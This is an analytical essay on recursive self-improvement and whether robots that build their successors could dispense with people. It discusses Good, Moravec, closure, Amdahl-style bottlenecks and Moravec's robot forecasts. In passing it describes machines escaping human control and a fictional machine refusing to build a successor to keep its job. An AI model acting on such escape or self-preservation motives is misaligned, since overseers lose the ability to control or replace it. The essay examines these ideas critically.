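# How robots that design their successors could stop needing human engineers

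## What it takes for machines to build better machines

In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec got a computer-controlled cart to navigate obstacle courses at ten metres an hour. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), an essay that dates back to 1976, he argued that machines as able as people would engineer their own hardware and software, and that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero in the long run. Could machines that design and make their own successors (the next, better generation of a machine or AI model) eventually stop needing human engineers, or any other people?

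Part of the answer is older than Moravec's essay. I. J. Good was a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
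2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

The first ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who built it, so it should be able to design a better machine, which should be a better designer still. Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

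If a machine is good enough at designing machines, it is hard to deny that it could design one better than itself. The claim that its successors will keep improving needs more support, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore requires gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next.

A larger gap in Good's argument is that it leaves out manufacturing. Smelting copper, etching a chip and bolting an arm to a torso are not purely intellectual activities, and nothing in Good's definition makes the machine any better at them. He comes closest to discussing production in an aside about a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment",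 but he did not say who would supply the equipment.

Most writers now call Good's process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the term, as Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). AI companies disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into the next model, while others count only full autonomy.

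Even the demanding definitions of AI self-improvement mostly concern research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an AI system that, given enough computing power, designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, defines the narrowest sense as AI producing better code and designs for the next generation. Its examples include manufacturing processes and robot bodies, but these are still examples of design, and the report leaves forecasts about robotics outside its scope. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that even autonomous self-improvement need not mean complete independence from human infrastructure, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research system that may still include human researchers.

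Leaving production out is reasonable for an AI model because the model is software. To produce its successor, somebody runs a training program on existing chips, so for a generation or two production can require only paying for computer time. Building a robot's successor requires mined materials, and so does making new chips once the old ones fail or run short.

### Four claims that travel together

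Talk of AI "building itself" tends to bundle these:

- Machines can design a successor.
- Machines can produce a successor, which means making it from materials, energy and parts.
- Machines can do both without people.
- Machines will in fact dispense with people.

A machine that can design its successor can't necessarily produce it, and one that can produce it may still need human help. When a program designs a better chip, a factory must still etch the layout into silicon before the chip can compute anything. Genewein and colleagues point out that physical work like this can't go arbitrarily fast, however fast the designer is. A robot that assembles a better robot does produce its successor, even if people mined the ore for the bolts and replace worn grippers.

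Even if machines could build better machines without human help, they might not have to. People might be cheaper for some jobs, or the law might require them. Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant, but only as a possibility, and his three steps do not lead to that conclusion.

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Research benchmarks provide evidence about design. Finding out whether machines could manage without people requires something more like an inventory of everything the machines use. Whether they will do without people depends partly on what owners, customers and governments choose.

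### Closure, and what people supply

Closure is the proportion of the things a system needs to copy itself that it can supply on its own. A system with full closure can copy itself with nothing from outside.

A gardener who wants a second potato patch just like the first might need 198 kilograms of seed potatoes and compost, plus a two-kilogram spade. If the first patch supplies the potatoes and compost but the spade comes from a shop, closure is 99% by weight but 67% by kinds of item, because the patch supplies two of the three. A closure figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted. The missing part may also be much the hardest to make. Potatoes grow in a summer, but making a spade from scratch requires a mine and a steelworks. Closure falls further if the gardener's labour, which these figures leave out, is counted as an outside supply.

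Engineers have worked out closure figures for real designs, among them NASA's plan for a lunar factory that copies itself. (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a different use for the word. There, a research system can have high closure with many people still in it, provided that the AI's contributions pass efficiently into further research.)

Today's AI and robots still depend on people for many things, starting with research ideas and the judgement of results. Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, but the company reported that people were still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Salvaggio argues that a loop without people needs some automatic signal to replace their judgement. Such signals are easiest to get where a computer can check the answer, as in coding. Genewein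 and colleagues count the lack of good enough signals among the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement.

Building better machines also takes things that no program can supply by thinking. People run the chip factories, assemble the servers and robots, mine the metals, keep the power on and repair what breaks. They also pay for this work and give permission for it. Genewein and colleagues list investment, chips, supply chains, energy and rare earths among the possible limits on AI progress, along with deliberate slowdown. Anthropic also acknowledges that chip fabrication or the electricity grid may set the pace, and that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change how industrial production works.

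Good estimated that simulating all the neurons in a human being would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that more than about £100 million could be raised, and thought even that might be difficult before the machine existed.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose machines take over most of this work but not all of it. How much faster does the whole process go?

The standard answer comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Engineers might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that they could cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold a computer to between five and seven times its old speed, however many processors they added. Amdahl gave no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's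 Law*, wrote one out, and with the letters changed to suit people and machines it is:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the work that only people can do, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster machines do the rest.

Suppose building a successor takes people 100 days of work, and machines can work 100 times faster. If people must still do 10% of the work, they need 10 days and the machines do the rest in 0.9 of a day. The total is 10.9 days, about 9 times faster than before. If people must do only 1%, they need one day and the machines need 0.99 of a day, so the whole job is done about 50 times faster.

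| Share only people can do (h) | Speed-up, s = 100 | Speed-up, s = 1,000 | Limit, however fast the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | none |

If people still do a tenth of the work, making the machines another ten times faster barely speeds up the whole process, because the human part takes as long as before. Anthropic has seen this in its own work, where human review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

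The slowest step may also be one that humans don't do, such as making the hardware. If that takes half the time between one generation and the next and doesn't speed up, designing 50 times faster makes the whole cycle only about twice as fast.

The formula holds for a fixed set of tasks done one after another, but real research is less rigid. When people and machines work at the same time, the total time is the longer of their two times instead of the sum. With h at 1% and s at 100, the work then takes one day instead of 1.99, so the speed-up doubles to 100, though it still cannot pass the limit in the last column. The value of s also varies, depending on how well many AI researchers can divide up a problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this may matter much more once automation makes research inputs grow very quickly.

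Gustafson challenged the assumption that the set of tasks is fixed. He noted that people who get a more powerful computer usually run a bigger problem rather than the same one sooner. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three physics programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was sequential. By Amdahl's reasoning, the speed-ups on 1,024 processors would be limited to roughly 110 to 200. The group got speed-ups of more than 1,000 on all three programs by letting the problems grow with the machine.

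Fast progress looks much more likely when the same reasoning is applied to AI research. If people work for 10% of the schedule and machines 100 times faster than people work for the other 90%, the amount of work done rises about 90-fold, compared with 9-fold under the original formula. But this holds only if the amount of human work stays the same as the machines do more. Gustafson found that to be roughly true of chores like loading a program, but it is plainly not true of code review, since more code means more to read. Running 90 times as many experiments also may not make a successor 90 times better.

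Tasks can also substitute for one another. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the severity of a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how much each needs the others. In a forum debate, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor grants that choosing experiments very well could make up for running them slowly, but insists that a complex process can still go only as fast as its slowest step allows.

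With the human share h at 1%, the process ran 50 times faster than before. But if that 1% is essential, such as deciding which results to believe or repairing the pump that cools the chips, no successor can be finished without people. Overlapping the work does not remove this dependence. Giving the machines more of the work steadily increases speed, but they still need people until the human share reaches zero.

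Machines could also need no human help and still work more slowly than people. If they did every task at half of human speed, h would be zero and s would be 0.5. Each successor would take them 200 days instead of 100.

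## Moravec's first argument: machines put to work as engineers

Good's argument begins with a machine that is better than everybody at everything. Moravec needed much less: machines that are only as good as human programmers and engineers, but cheaper. He first made his argument in the 1976 essay, extended it in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), and returned to it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Put together, it goes like this:

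1. Machines will match people at programming and engineering.
2. They will cost less to make and keep than people do.
3. People will set them to improving their own software and hardware, so each generation will be smarter and cheaper than the last.
4. The societies that expand fastest will come to dominate the others.
5. In space, machines avoid the cost of keeping people alive, so societies with few people in them will expand fastest there.
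6. So in the long run the ratio of people to machines approaches zero.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the ratio of people to robots can fall without the number of people falling. Suppose the population stays at eight billion while the number of robots starts at eight million and doubles every year. There would be about as many robots as people after ten years, and about a thousand robots for each person after twenty. Moravec wrote that humans would not necessarily become fewer. A low ratio also doesn't show that the machines could manage alone, since the one person among many robots may still be doing something essential.

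### Cheap engineers

Moravec's case for human-level machines rested mostly on computing power. In the 1976 essay, he assumed the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, and compared it with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He calculated that the brain was roughly a million times more powerful. He thought falling prices would close the gap in about ten years, though he soon moved the date back.

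He also expected the software to keep up, partly because intelligence had evolved more than once. The octopus lineage split from ours before brains existed, yet one octopus was filmed working out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl to reach the lobster inside.

Machines could start helping long before they reached human level. Faster computers would let researchers try wasteful methods that were impractical before, and the resulting programs would speed up the next round of research. Moravec called such programs "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". By 1978 engineers were already using computers to design every new integrated circuit.

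Moravec gave robot bodies one sentence, in which he assumed that sensors and effectors (the motors and grippers with which a robot acts) would match human performance because existing ones already beat it in many areas. A camera that sees in the dark and a motor that lifts a car do beat it, but neither can thread a wire through a housing. The same essay lists seeing among the tasks that computers did worst, and by the time of *Mind Children* the contrast between what computers did well and what they did badly had become one of his themes. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a *New Yorker* review of the book, Leithauser (1989) remarked that it is easier to teach a robot expert chess than to teach it to move the pieces. Machines might therefore become good engineers long before they become good mechanics.

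Moravec gives more data for his claim about cost. He plotted the price of a transistor, which fell from about $100 in 1951 to a twentieth of a cent in 1976, and found that the price of an electronic switch fell tenfold every five years. In some periods it fell as much as a hundredfold in five years. These steeper falls came when electronics became cheap enough for a mass market, as with transistor radios and pocket calculators, so they depended on millions of people buying the products.

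Moravec had another reason to expect cheap robots: other robots would assemble them. Their low cost therefore depends partly on robots already being able to do factory work, which the argument has not yet shown.

### Better designs from the same factories

Moravec's 1976 essay contains a reason to doubt that each generation would improve on the last, along with a partial answer. Moravec noted that finding the best way to assemble a device usually means searching through a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. With two options for each of 30 components, there are about a billion possible designs.

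Moravec's answer was to design in stages. Three groups of ten components take about 1,000 trials each, and fitting the groups together takes a few more, for a total of about 3,080 trials instead of a billion. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, but it takes far less time to find. Moravec thought that human technology developed this way, as did evolution, which produced cells before organs and organs before animals.

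Dividing a design into groups of components helps less as devices get more complicated. Moravec's estimate includes a term for overall planning, which he took to be small but which grows exponentially with the number of stages. With 300 components in groups of ten, there are 30 stages, and planning alone takes about a billion trials. Designers can use larger groups, or groups of groups, and a clever machine wouldn't try every option. But if each generation is more complicated than the last, it is also harder to design, and Moravec did not show that the extra intelligence would always outweigh the extra difficulty.

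If it does, the machines still have only a better design. They might redesign a robot arm to use 20 parts instead of 50, which would make it much cheaper to assemble, but somebody still has to cast the parts and wind the motors.

Whether each generation will be cheaper as well as smarter therefore depends on how much of the cost a designer can remove. Good design can save a great deal of material and labour, but people or machines must still do the labour that remains.

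### Factories in the asteroids

Moravec takes people out of production, as opposed to design, when he turns to space. People in orbit need air, pressure, something like gravity, and protection from radiation, while a suitable machine can run on raw sunlight in a vacuum. Moravec compared the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, with the Viking mission, which landed machines on Mars for one billion. The missions did different jobs, as he partly admitted: he thought Viking would have taught us more than Apollo if its landers had been as capable as people. Still, the cost of life support is real, and this is one of the best-supported parts of his argument about space.

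He then imagined factories in the asteroid belt that would copy themselves:

1. Solar-powered machines prospect for raw materials and deliver them to large automatic processing plants.
2. The plants turn out metals, semiconductors and plastics.
3. Robots make these into components, and assemble the components into more robots and more plants.
4. When machines break, the system recycles them.

Moravec pointed out that the whole system grows exponentially if it makes new machines faster than the old ones wear out. For example, a colony that builds 30 robots a year for every 100 it has, and loses 10, will grow by 20% a year. If it loses more than it builds, it will shrink unless people send more robots.

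That condition is correct, but it assumes full closure, and achieving that is most of the difficulty. A colony that has to import even one kind of bearing can grow only as fast as the bearings arrive from Earth. Moravec did list semiconductors, which are among the hardest things to make, but he gave no inventory of parts or estimate of how long anything would take. NASA's engineers had to attempt both when they later planned a self-copying factory for the Moon.

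Moravec expected that people in space industry would at first supervise the machines and buy raw materials from Earth or from human settlements in space. He expected the machines' physical growth to speed up once space industry no longer needed people, and their intellectual growth to speed up once they became more intelligent than people. These are separate events, because machines might learn to run a mine without help and still be poor at research, or the other way round.

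The asteroid factories would also have owners. Moravec wrote that a small part of the factories' output could make someone "very, very rich". So the machines could operate without human workers and still serve a human owner.

Ten years later, in *Mind Children*, Moravec made the claim more general. He wrote that machines would sooner or later know enough to "handle their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". This adds maintenance and reproduction to Good's explosion, which was about self-improvement alone. But Moravec treats knowledge as the only thing the machines still lack, and leaves out materials and equipment.

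John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, reviewed the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publishing it but found the projections of computer power rather dull, "though not inaccurate". He complained that many of the proposals for building extremely small computers involved wishful thinking that Moravec had not sufficiently acknowledged.

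### The genetic takeover

In *Mind Children*, Moravec described the moment when machines can manage without help as the completion of a "genetic takeover". According to Tyler's *Memetic Takeover*, the term comes from a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who suggested that clay carried hereditary information before there was anything as complicated as DNA. According to Frozen Evolution's *Clay hypothesis of the origin of life*, clay crystals grow in layers, and each new layer copies the surface below it, including many of the defects. This gives the crystals a simple kind of heredity. In *Life's Crystal Code*, Cairns-Smith compares the order of the layers to the order of the base pairs in DNA.

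*The Origin of Life* describes a takeover as a process in which a second genetic material arises from molecules that form under the first one's control, rather than through gradual changes to the first. Clay might at first have favoured certain organic molecules because they helped it to spread. Once those molecules could reproduce without the clay, it would have had no further part in heredity.

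Moravec thought the same thing was happening again. Human genes build brains, and brains support culture, which people pass on through speech, books and computers instead of DNA. Culture produces machines, and when those machines can build and improve themselves, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He evidently thought the process had already started, since he titled a 1989 paper on the idea *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*.

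Part of this is well supported. Nautilus reports on researchers who argue that culture is now far ahead of genes in human evolution, because cultural change can take days or years where genetic change takes decades or centuries. But culture can change faster than genes and still need people. A library holds far more information than a bacterium but, unlike the bacterium, can't reproduce or even maintain itself.

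A complete takeover would therefore require culture to have equipment that copies its information, builds everything else, and builds more of the equipment, as a living cell already does. Tyler compares the present situation to the horse and cart, in which an animal and a machine each do part of the work. The comparison with clay helps to show what the final stage would involve, but it gives little reason to expect that stage to arrive, and the takeover from clay is itself only a hypothesis.

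### Could anyone stop?

Moravec raised the objection that any sane person would try to delay these developments for as long as possible. He answered that a single country couldn't stop without losing to others. If the United States alone gave up technological development, he argued, it would soon fall to Soviet military power or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would then matter about as much to the world as the opinions of a religious cult.

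This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it has little bearing on stopping together. Moravec thought it would take a miracle, and an evil one, for the whole human race to agree to stop. He based this mainly on a comparison with evolution, in which societies that expand quickly replace the ones that don't, but societies, unlike organisms, can negotiate treaties.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a retired MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, attacked this way of thinking in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* (1990), a lecture against *Mind Children*. He told his audience not to use the argument that "if I don't do it, someone else will", since it could excuse anything, including rape. He pointed out that biologists had once agreed to a moratorium on gene technology. He also suggested that if the Soviet Union and the United States were no longer in conflict,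 they could build a Mars ship and a particle accelerator together instead of each needing its own.

But when a listener asked for recent American projects that scientists had stopped because of such worries, Weizenbaum had few to offer. Besides the moratorium, he mentioned several professors he knew who had dropped research that could have served the Vietnam War. Competition makes Moravec's process likely but not inevitable. Researchers sometimes hold back, as these examples show, but stopping the process would require rival governments to give up something as profitable as cheap labour for decades, and the examples don't show that they would.

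Moravec later described a way for machines to escape that doesn't require rival nations. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, reports that Moravec expected laws and police to keep robot companies under control on Earth, although he agreed that the arrangement would be unstable. Machines could escape if a company went out of business and left its research division running in space with nobody in charge. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition among the machines would take over only after they had escaped.

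Moravec argued in 1978 that if the whole species did stop, it would almost certainly die out. A deadly virus, an asteroid or an exploding star would eventually threaten it, and a bigger, more capable culture would cope better. Since the biggest disasters are also the rarest, a culture that grew fast enough would have some chance of surviving forever.

The arithmetic is correct. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% a century, a civilization has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand centuries. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance of lasting forever is about 98%.

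This argument works only if growth reduces the total risk, though. Moravec listed only disasters that come from outside, and left out those that a growing civilization might bring on itself, such as nuclear war or a disaster caused by the machines. Nor did he explain why people would have to give way to machines for the risk to fall. Finding and deflecting asteroids takes telescopes and rockets, which people can build. A society could also slow down without stopping. Weizenbaum, who wanted a moratorium on very expensive science, asked what the hurry was, since our grandchildren might like to do some research too. The danger of waiting depends on how often the disasters come, and Moravec gave no figures.

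A bigger problem with using extinction as the threat is that Moravec's alternative isn't designed to prevent it. He warned that the human race would disappear if it stopped, but his alternative saves only human culture, which machines would carry on.

### Good news or a final solution?

Moravec thought this mattered less than most people would. In 1976 he reasoned that we are all going to die anyway and that whatever survives of us will be in our children and our culture, so we should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible. He thought the machines would take with them everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes, and could even bring back a whole human community if there were ever a reason to.

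Moravec also described a way for people who did not want to be replaced to join the machines. A robot surgeon would simulate about a hundred of the patient's neurons at a time on a computer. The patient, still conscious, would press a button to switch between the neurons and the simulation. If the patient noticed no difference, the surgeon would remove those neurons and move to the next group. Eventually the patient's mind would be running on the computer. If the operation worked and the result really was the patient, it would be hard to say whether the machines had replaced people or absorbed them.

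When Platt suggested that the robots would bring about our demise, Moravec replied that they would be a continuation of us, and no more our extinction than a new generation of children is the extinction of its parents. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, because children are people, and his critics deny that robots would be our descendants in any sense that should console us. Leithauser, who liked the book, thought that Moravec had passed too quickly over its darker implications and criticized him for not asking whether some human activities will always be beyond machines.

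Weizenbaum was horrified, though he had heard such ideas before. He recalled a university seminar about twenty years earlier where someone asked where their loyalty would lie in a conflict between human beings and the intelligence in the universe, and only he chose human beings. The title of his lecture means "Artificial Intelligence as the Final Solution of the Human Question". Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, and he chose the words deliberately. Platt reports that he also called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

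Weizenbaum did not think Moravec's plans would work, but he said this hardly mattered. He had read about 25 reviews of the book, and they all discussed whether the plans were feasible. The idea itself frightened him. He argued that if people come to believe humanity is going to disappear anyway, even a nuclear war may start to seem not so bad.

He explained the comparison with the Nazis in an interview with Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. The Nazis portrayed Jews as vermin, which made it easier to murder them, and he thought that describing people as nothing more than information-processing machines would also destroy respect for them. He accepted that the description was useful in science, and objected only to the claim that people are nothing more than that.

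None of this refutes the claims about cost, engineering or space, and Weizenbaum offered no evidence that Moravec's readers had come to care less about other people. The comparison is also harsh on a man who wanted to preserve every human mind he could, though Weizenbaum did say that Moravec was no Nazi.

Weizenbaum's objection has more force against the idea that nobody can stop the work. Moravec told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Weizenbaum thought that perhaps the most widespread disease in the world was the individual's belief in being powerless. This belief can be self-fulfilling, because if every engineer is sure that someone else will build the machines, nobody has much reason to refuse. In February 1990, he asked his listeners to think of what had happened in Europe in the previous six months, which everyone would have thought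 impossible. The Berlin Wall had fallen in November, and the Soviet bloc, which Moravec had expected to punish any American halt, was collapsing.

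## Moravec's timetable for universal robots and how it has fared

Moravec wrote a single sentence about robot bodies in the 1970s, but in the 1990s he wrote about them at length and predicted dates. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted a mass-produced, general-purpose machine that would do for physical work what the personal computer does for information. Its owner could run one program to clean the bathroom and another to weed the lawn. He expected this universal robot to go through four generations, about one a decade, before it matched people at everything.

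In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec gave each generation of robots a computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He raised all the figures in *Rise of the Robots* (1999).

| Generation | What it adds | Dates (1991 and 1993) | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fixed programs for many chores | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second | Learning | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
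| Third | Simulating the world | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Fourth | Reasoning | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

### From beef Stroganoff to "make a smarter robot"

Moravec illustrated the differences with the example of a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef for a Stroganoff. A robot with a fixed program will bang it every time, until the owner gives it more room or the software company sends a fix. A learning robot has weighted alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the other hand. A collision lowers the weight of whatever the robot has just done and a finished job raises it, so after enough collisions the robot switches hands. A simulating robot rehearses the whole meal beforehand, so it bangs its elbow only in the simulation. A reasoning robot can also draw conclusions from its simulation, and can work out a plan when its owner gives it only a goal.

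Each generation takes on board a job that supercomputers at the factory did for the last one, usually with people supervising:

- For the fixed-program robots, factory machines of about 100,000 MIPS learn how to recognize, grip and assemble things, and the robots receive the finished results. Learning robots do some of this learning themselves.
- For the learning robots, factory machines of about 3 million MIPS simulate a robot at work, which weeds out bad training programs before they break anything. Simulating robots carry the simulator with them.
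- For the simulating robots, factory machines of about 100 million MIPS take a complicated goal and work out the steps. Reasoning robots do this for themselves.

The factory machines would plan their work with a theorem prover, which treats a plan as a proof. Given an accurate description of how things are and how they should be, it searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Moravec's example for the factory machines of 2025 was finding the actions that would assemble a robot from a design in a database.

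Moravec expected reasoning robots to accept goals as broad as "earn a living", "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot", and to design their own successors. He thought that by then machines could replace people in every essential task, including research and running companies.

Making robots smarter is largely a design problem, separate from the production problem of making more of them. In Moravec's timetable, the same machine becomes able to do both at about the same time, so there is no long period in which machines can design their successors but still need people to build them.

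The 1993 figures are flawed because they give the robots much less computing power than the factory machines whose work they take over. The learning and simulating robots have about a third as much, which better programming might make up for, but the reasoning robots have only 3% as much. Moravec's 1999 figure of 100 million MIPS removes the discrepancy, though he calculated it differently.

### Measuring a brain in MIPS

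That route started at the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and Moravec's own field had written programs that do the same job. The 1999 calculation goes like this:

1. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. An efficient vision program needs at least 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
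3. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's image-processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams, so the brain is 75,000 times heavier.
4. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

Moravec had spent decades writing vision programs, so his figure for the retina is fairly reliable. Extrapolating from a fiftieth of a gram to the whole brain is much less reliable, because it assumes that every gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retinal circuitry and that programmers could imitate all of it as efficiently as they imitate edge detection. Moravec himself called this a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), where he also wrote that a detection takes a few hundred instructions. Using 300 instructions instead of 100 triples the estimate for the whole brain to 225 million MIPS.

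Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), he calculated that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check rules out very little, because nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

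Moravec's estimates had been rising for decades, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the 1970s he estimated about 1 million MIPS, based on how often neurons switch. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 million. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 million. The 3 million MIPS he gave a human-class robot in 1993 was low even by his own estimates at the time.

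Each revision made the target ten times harder to reach, but computers were getting cheaper so quickly that his predicted date for the hardware barely moved. In the 1980s Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to match his new, higher figure for the brain by about 2030.

Over 25 years of forecasting, Moravec's estimate for human-level machines went from ten years away to fifty. He later recalled that his 1970s forecast of ten years had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. In 1999 he expected a machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he moved the first universal robots from 2010 to 2020 and thought the reasoning generation, now at 300 million MIPS, might be available within 50 years.

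### The score in late 2026

Moravec's forecast for computing power, made almost thirty years ahead, has held up very well. In 2004, Virginia Tech reached 10 trillion operations a second by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a record low cost of about $6 million. Today a top gaming graphics card does roughly ten times as much arithmetic and costs a few thousand dollars. The match is not exact, because graphics cards are less flexible than the general-purpose computers Moravec had in mind and cost more than the $1,000 he forecast.

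He was also right about the simplest household robots. In 1999 he imagined a vacuum cleaner, low enough to fit under some furniture, that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Shops now sell vacuum cleaners that do all of this. He also expected carts that could find their own way around warehouses, and in 2003 he co-founded Seegrid to make them.

Moravec thought robot vacuum cleaners would soon have arms. He expected competition to lead to robots that dust, scrub and pick things up, and then, perhaps by 2010, to a universal robot able to do almost any simple chore. No robot on sale in 2026 can do that. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that LG and Weave Robotics sell humanoids for several thousand dollars, but these are still products for early adopters. Another home robot, Neo, attempts chores while a person in a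 virtual-reality headset controls it remotely.

Stairs are a good test because Moravec wanted even his fixed-program robots to handle them safely and reliably. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), a reporter asked researchers behind Atlas and Digit, two of the most respected humanoids, whether their robots could handle any staircase or doorway. One said "Not reliably", and the other did not think the problem was totally solved.

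Machine reasoning has advanced faster than Moravec expected. He predicted programs that reason better than people in the 2030s, but language models already do research-level mathematics, and AI companies are giving them a growing share of the companies' own research. In 1999 he also predicted that by 2050, cheap, mass-produced "robot scientists" would have discovered most scientific knowledge. So far, AI has advanced further in the intellectual work of science than in the lab work. According to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026), AI can read a field's literature in an afternoon and design molecules that no chemist would think of, but robots struggle with pipettes. The article describes a Harvard graduate student who has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of hundreds of mice and calls the surgery "more of an art than a science".

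The abilities in the table have also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. In April 2026 the robotics company Physical Intelligence released a model that can steer a robot towards pictures of its next subgoals. A second, smaller model generates the pictures while the robot works, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. This is a simple form of the lookahead that Moravec expected in the 2020s from robots that simulate. He was on time on that point, but no company has met his specification for the fixed-program robots he expected in 2010.

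In 1999 Moravec wrote that if computing power was not enough to produce human abilities, we would one day find skills that robots could not master even with as much computing power as a whole brain. Robots with access to far more than 5,000 MIPS still can't do the chores he thought 5,000 MIPS would allow, so he was wrong about how much computing power chores require. Robots may fail at these chores because they lack experience, as evidence from 2026 suggests, so their failure doesn't show that brains have some ingredient that computers lack.

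### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is roboticists' name for the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing, moving and handling things. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* traces it to *Mind Children*. In 1991, Moravec estimated that the average computer was about a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and about a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

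His explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are bad at it, though we had nothing to compare ourselves with until computers arrived. Early computers looked clever because our brains do arithmetic so inefficiently. To illustrate this, Moravec imagined a brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. It would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as the 1-MIPS computers that researchers used for decades.

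*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes the paradox and says nobody has ever tested it empirically. The article argues that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, that it can't predict what will be hard for AI, and that the evolutionary explanation is dubious. The point about researchers' choices is serious. Telling whether a light is on is easy for people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but nobody cites either as an example. If people remember only the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, they will see a paradox whether or not there is a general rule.

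The paradox's record as a prediction is mixed too. Moravec's 1978 list of the hardest things to automate included hearing and common-sense reasoning as well as seeing. Computers now recognize faces, transcribe speech and answer everyday questions, but handling objects remains hard to automate. A better explanation for this than evolution is the amount of data available. The internet is full of text, speech and pictures from which a program can learn, but hardly anyone has recorded how fingers move when they button a shirt. Evolution explains the difference less well, since animals have been seeing for at least as long as they have been grasping.

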